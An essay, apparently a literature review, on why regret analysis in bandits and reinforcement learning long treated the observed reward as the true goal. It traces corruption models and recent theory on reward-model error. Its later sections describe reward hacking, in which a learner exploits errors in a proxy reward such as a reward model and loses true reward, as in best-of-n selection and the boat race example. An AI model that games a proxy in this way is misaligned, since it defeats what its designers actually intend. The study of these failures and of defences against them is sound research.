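The early bandit problems had payoffs that anyone could count. In 1933, William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments while still finding out which was better. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, put the problem in a general form. An experimenter draws n observations from two populations and wants their sum to be as large as possible. In his main example, the populations are two coins of unknown bias, and the player gets $1 for each head. Robbins judged a rule by how much it loses per toss because the player doesn't know which coin is better, which is the average regret:

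- Picking a coin at random and never switching can lose 50 cents per toss.
- Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run.
- Playing the coin with the better average so far, apart from increasingly rare tests of both coins, brings the loss per toss down to zero in the limit.

In this game the observed reward is the true reward, because the player wants dollars and receives dollars. But Robbins's list of populations also includes varieties of seed and medical treatments, where someone has to decide what number to record. Later bandit models of clinical trials recorded 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and typically needed each result before the next patient arrived. This favours outcomes that doctors can observe quickly. Suppose treatment A clears symptoms within a week in 80 per cent of patients and treatment B in 60 per cent,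 but more of B's patients are alive five years later. A trial that assigns treatments based on the one-week results will give nearly everyone A.

In online advertising, the payoff is easy to measure only for the platform running the learner. In an example from Lykouris and colleagues, the platform chooses an advert for each page view and earns a reward if the user clicks. They write that without click fraud this would be "a textbook example of stochastic bandits". Under pay-per-click pricing, a click earns the platform money, much like a head in Robbins's game. But a click does not show whether the advertiser gained a customer or whether the user was glad to have clicked.

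The question was therefore still necessary, though the founding examples may have made it easy to overlook. Robbins warned against finding the best solution to the wrong problem, but he was arguing that his problem was closer to what experimenters often want than testing a hypothesis or estimating a parameter, and he did not question the payoff.

### A goal that someone else supplies

In control theory, an engineer writes down a cost, such as fuel used plus the squared distance from a target, and uses the theory to find the controller that minimises it. Statistical decision theory also takes as given a function that scores each decision, for example 0 for a correct one and 1 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning inherited this separation between specifying an objective and optimising it. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reward function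 as "part of the environment" and beyond the agent's influence.

The convention that the designer chooses the goal is well documented, but it explains only part of the neglect. Under this convention, a theorist has no need to ask whether r* is a good goal, but could still ask what happens when the learner receives something other than r*. A short circuit in a reward sensor, for example, is a measurement fault of the kind statisticians routinely study, and it has nothing to do with the designer's choice of goal.

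Some researchers treated the reward as something to work out rather than leaving it to the designer. Singh and colleagues asked in 2009 which reward function a designer should give a learning agent, and by 2012 Regan and Boutilier had a method for questioning the designer about the reward. Neither group started from a learner that keeps receiving false rewards.

### Transitions as the harder problem

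Some researchers give reasons for assuming a known reward. Azar and colleagues do so because they see no real difficulty in extending their algorithm to an unknown one. Their paragraph on the paper's limitations mentions the fixed episode length, the assumption that the learner knows this length, and the large number of steps needed before the bound improves on earlier ones, but not the known reward. *Open Problem* (2024), on reinforcement learning with kernel methods, assumes the reward is deterministic and known "for simplicity".

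*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows how little the mathematics changes when rewards are assumed to be known. It analyses unknown rewards first, then obtains the bound for known rewards by deleting the reward-estimation terms and leaving the transition terms unchanged.

The assumption persists. "In most applications, as in many theoretical papers, the reward function is known," write Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*. They add that the transitions account for most of the problem's complexity. They study tasks in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent, while the agent already knows how the rest responds to its actions. The learner then has to estimate only the independent part. Over K episodes of H steps, the leading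 term of its regret bound is of order

H²√(S₁K), compared with H²√(S₁S₂AK) for the standard method,

where S₁ is the number of states of the independent part, S₂ the number of states of the rest, and A the number of actions. With 50 water levels in a reservoir and ten possible releases of water, the new term is smaller by a factor of √500, or about 22, however many weather states there are.

But the reward in such applications may not really be known. The reservoir's operator has to meet daily demand for water without letting the reservoir overflow, so the reward function must set how bad a shortage is relative to a flood. The learner may know what weights the designer chose, but those weights may be wrong. In the same paper's other main example, a trader buys and sells a stock. A large order can move the market price, which would break the assumption that prices change independently of the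 agent. Maran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, the theorist can move this effect into the reward function. The "known" reward then includes an empirical estimate of how the market reacts, and that estimate may be wrong.

Other papers make the opposite simplification. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Bandit Feedback*, Neu and Olkhovskaya (2020) let an adversary change the reward function between episodes but tell the learner the exact transitions. The learner sees only the rewards of its own actions, and its regret over T episodes is of order √(dHT), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. This regret is still defined by the same rewards that the learner observes. The difficulty of learning transitions therefore explains why some papers take the reward as known, but not why papers with unknown rewards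 treat each observation as accurate or unbiased.

### Nothing to prove without an assumed link

By the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can't guarantee good performance if the observed reward may have any relation to the true one. Everitt and colleagues took this as a reason to state precisely how the two rewards are related. A theorist who stops assuming they are equal needs another assumption, and it isn't obvious which to choose. This difficulty may have discouraged people from studying misspecified reward, but no researcher quoted here says so. The theorem appeared only in 2017, though the underlying point is simple enough that researchers could have noticed it before then.

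The main objection is that theorists routinely assume links of this kind, such as when they require noise to average to zero or assume realizability. Partial monitoring assumes a known link between the feedback and a reward that the learner may never see.

Bandit theory had also produced a modest assumption linking true and corrupted reward before Lykouris and colleagues defined C. They describe a 2014 model by Seldin and Slivkins that allows contaminated data if the contamination does not react to the learner and never reduces the gap between arms by more than half. If two arms had means of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap would have to stay at 0.15 or more, so the better arm would always look better. The need for an assumption therefore does not explain why so many analyses chose the strongest one, that the observed reward is correct on average.

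### Linear losses that leave no rates to compare

A persistent error in the reward can make every learner's regret grow linearly with T, the number of rounds. Researchers compare algorithms mainly by how fast their regret grows, such as log T or √T, and consider linear growth a failure. If every algorithm has linear regret, this comparison no longer separates them, and researchers have much less incentive to prove sharper bounds. This explanation for why they rarely asked whether the reward was right is pure inference, though it fits the way the field defines success.

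However, a linear loss still has a size, and researchers can compare algorithms by that. Bounds for misspecified model classes already contain a term proportional to T. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, make such a comparison for a wrong reward. For each prompt, a system draws n answers from a language model and uses a reward model to choose one. Regret is the shortfall in true reward, which the system never sees. It depends on two quantities:

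- ε, the root mean squared error of the reward model on the language model's answers;
- C*, the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more likely the comparison policy makes its answers than the language model does. If the comparison policy chooses evenly among the better half of the answers, C* is 2.

For any method there is a case in which it loses at least ¼·ε√C* per prompt, so no amount of data brings the average loss to zero. But some methods can lose much more than this minimum. Always choosing the highest-scoring of n sampled answers can lose an amount of order ε√n, so quadrupling n can double the loss, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

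Jain and colleagues add random noise of scale σ to every score before choosing. With enough draws, and if the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution, the loss is at most of order

σC* + ε²/σ + ε√C*.

The first term rises with σ because heavy noise hides real differences in quality. The second falls because noise makes it harder to exploit the reward model's errors. The best balance is σ = ε/√C*. For ε = 0.35 and C* = 2, this gives σ ≈ 0.25 and a bound of about 1.5, compared with a floor of 0.12. The noise also protects the privacy of the people whose ratings trained the reward model. A loose enough privacy requirement needs no more noise than the best balance does.

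The bound holds only if the number of draws grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by σ. In this example, rewards of up to 5 would require more than two billion draws. A second algorithm in the paper, based on rejection sampling, avoids the exponential requirement. A theorist can therefore rank these methods and prove that one is close to the best possible, even though all of them may lose a fixed amount on every prompt.

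### Corruption as fraud

Lykouris and colleagues motivated their model with click fraud, fake reviews and email spam. In all their examples, "the vast majority of the input follows a predictable pattern" and only a fraction is corrupt. These examples fit a model of an outside adversary with a limited budget, but not one of a scoring rule with a permanent fault. Their influence on which questions later researchers asked is an inference.

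Even this paper includes examples without an attacker, such as the restaurant next to a building site, errors in economic data, and internet searches that spike after unpredictable events. The faults in these examples are still temporary or confined to a small part of the data. The assumption of a small budget therefore seems to have shaped the theory more than the assumption of an attacker did.

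Theorists also studied corruption for reasons other than fraud. Lykouris and colleagues mention a bandit model that Gajane and co-authors designed for privacy. Everitt and colleagues began with software bugs, broken sensors and deceived supervisors. The focus on fraud explains the form one branch took after 2018, but it doesn't explain why regret analysis in the decades before rarely asked whether the reward was right.

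Statisticians had thought about cheating long before click fraud. In the same 1951 lecture in which he posed the problem of the two coins, Robbins described an "unscrupulous experimenter" who wants to make a statistician reject a true hypothesis. A standard test rejects the hypothesis when the sum of n observations exceeds a√n, where a is a constant. With a = 3.09 and a sample size fixed in advance, the test rejects a true hypothesis about once in 1,000 times. But if sampling continues indefinitely, the sum is certain to pass the threshold at some point, and the experimenter can stop there. Robbins added that this can happen without any intent to deceive, because the experimenter and the statistician are often the same person. He applied this point only to the decision to stop, not to the observations themselves.

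### Studying optimisation apart from the goal

Regret analysis may also have had no need to ask whether the reward was right. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, gives the general argument for this view. Geometry is about ideal points and lines, and applying it to real objects requires rules that connect the two. According to Wald, these rules are always somewhat vague and "can never form a part of the theory itself". He was writing about probability, but the argument carries over to reward. The assumption that the number in the log is what the designer wants would then be a rule of application. If it were wrong, the theorems of regret analysis would still be true, just as the theorems of geometry are still true when a surveyor's string sags and the measurements are wrong.

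This separation is useful because it lets the UCB1 theorem apply equally to clicks, cures and dollars, and the designer can change the reward without a new proof. Even when the reward is wrong, the classical results still bound the part of true regret that comes from learning.

One reply is that people read the guarantees as claims about performance. The papers' wording encourages this. Azar and colleagues measure "the performance of the learner" by regret, and Maran and colleagues describe a no-regret algorithm as one whose average performance converges to the optimum. Both statements are correct for the reward in the model, but a reader could miss that a system can meet the guarantee and still do badly by the designer's standards. These two examples don't establish how common this misreading is.

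A more serious reply is that the reward and the optimiser are harder to separate than measurement and theorem are in geometry. A surveyor's string sags by the same amount whichever theorem the surveyor uses, but the damage from a faulty reward depends on the optimiser. In the setting that Jain and colleagues study, the top-scoring of 99 answers beats a random answer 99 per cent of the time according to the reward model, r̂, but picking the top scorer can lose more of the true reward, r*, as the number of answers grows. Since a better optimiser of r̂ can do worse on r*, a designer can't choose the algorithm first and check the reward afterwards as if the two tasks were independent.

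Part of Wald's rule of application can also be stated mathematically. Once a model contains both r* and r̂, the relation between them is a precise assumption with provable consequences. The relation between r* and what people actually want remains vague, and no theorem removes that vagueness. The defence therefore works for a paper about exploration, but it does not justify using that paper's bound as evidence that a deployed system will do what its designer intended.

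### Whether "rarely" still holds

Only a count of papers could show how rare the question was or is, but one reference list gives a hint of the timing. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a paragraph on the theory of learning from human preferences and of staying close to a reference policy. That paragraph cites 13 papers, one from 2020 and 12 from 2023 or later. The list is not a survey, and not all of these papers ask whether the reward is right. But training a language model on human feedback involves a learned reward model that is known to be imperfect, so it is natural to write the true reward r* and the learned reward r̂ as separate symbols.

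In theorems from 2025 and 2026, Fluri, Monteiro Paes, Marklund and their co-authors, among others, do this to study how much harm a faulty proxy can cause.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the question into a design method. They start from the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and co-authors, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. Instead of trusting the proxy, they look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward with the given correlation ρ. Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the reference policy. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

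ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²).

For a policy with g = 1 and χ² = 1.5, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a gain of at least 0.38 over the reference policy. With a correlation of 0.5 the bound is −0.11, so the same policy might be worse than the reference. The bound applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits, because the true reward could be arbitrarily bad anywhere else without affecting the correlation. If the reference policy never entered the boat race's lagoon, the method would keep the boat out, but it would also rule out any shortcut the reference policy had never taken.

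*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by giving the learner one reward for a whole trajectory instead of one at every step. If transitions are deterministic, the algorithm can work out step rewards from a candidate value function. For example, if the best achievable future reward falls from 10 to 7 after the best action in a state, the implied reward for that step is 3. The algorithm then checks whether the implied rewards add up to the reward observed for the trajectory. Feedback is much scarcer in this model, but the trajectory reward is still the quantity that the learner should maximise.

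Hong and colleagues still use "misspecification" in its usual sense, to mean that the learner's class of functions is too simple. Their learner observes the true reward plus noise that averages to zero, and its main guarantees hold only if it is given the size of the misspecification.

| Work | What the learner sees | What counts as success | Assumed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maran and colleagues | the whole reward function | low regret in that reward | the two are identical |
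| *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* | one reward per trajectory | high expected outcome | the outcome is correct on average |
| Hong and colleagues | a noisy reward for each action | low regret in its mean, with a penalty for leaving a reference policy | the noise averages to zero |
| Jain and colleagues | a reward model's scores | low regret in a hidden true reward | limited average error and good coverage |
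| Liu and colleagues | a proxy reward | high hidden reward in the worst case | a given correlation and good coverage |

The word "rarely" is too strong for recent theory about language models and reward hacking, though work on exploration in MDPs can still take the reward as given without comment. The newer papers have replaced the assumption that the reward is right with assumptions about how wrong it is, and these are hard to check. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage coefficient is unknown in practice, so a developer can't verify whether the privacy noise is small enough to leave the bound unaffected. A developer can estimate a reward model's error or its correlation with the true reward only by comparing its scores with something more trustworthy, such as careful human ratings. Those ratings then stand in for the true reward, r*, and may also contain errors.
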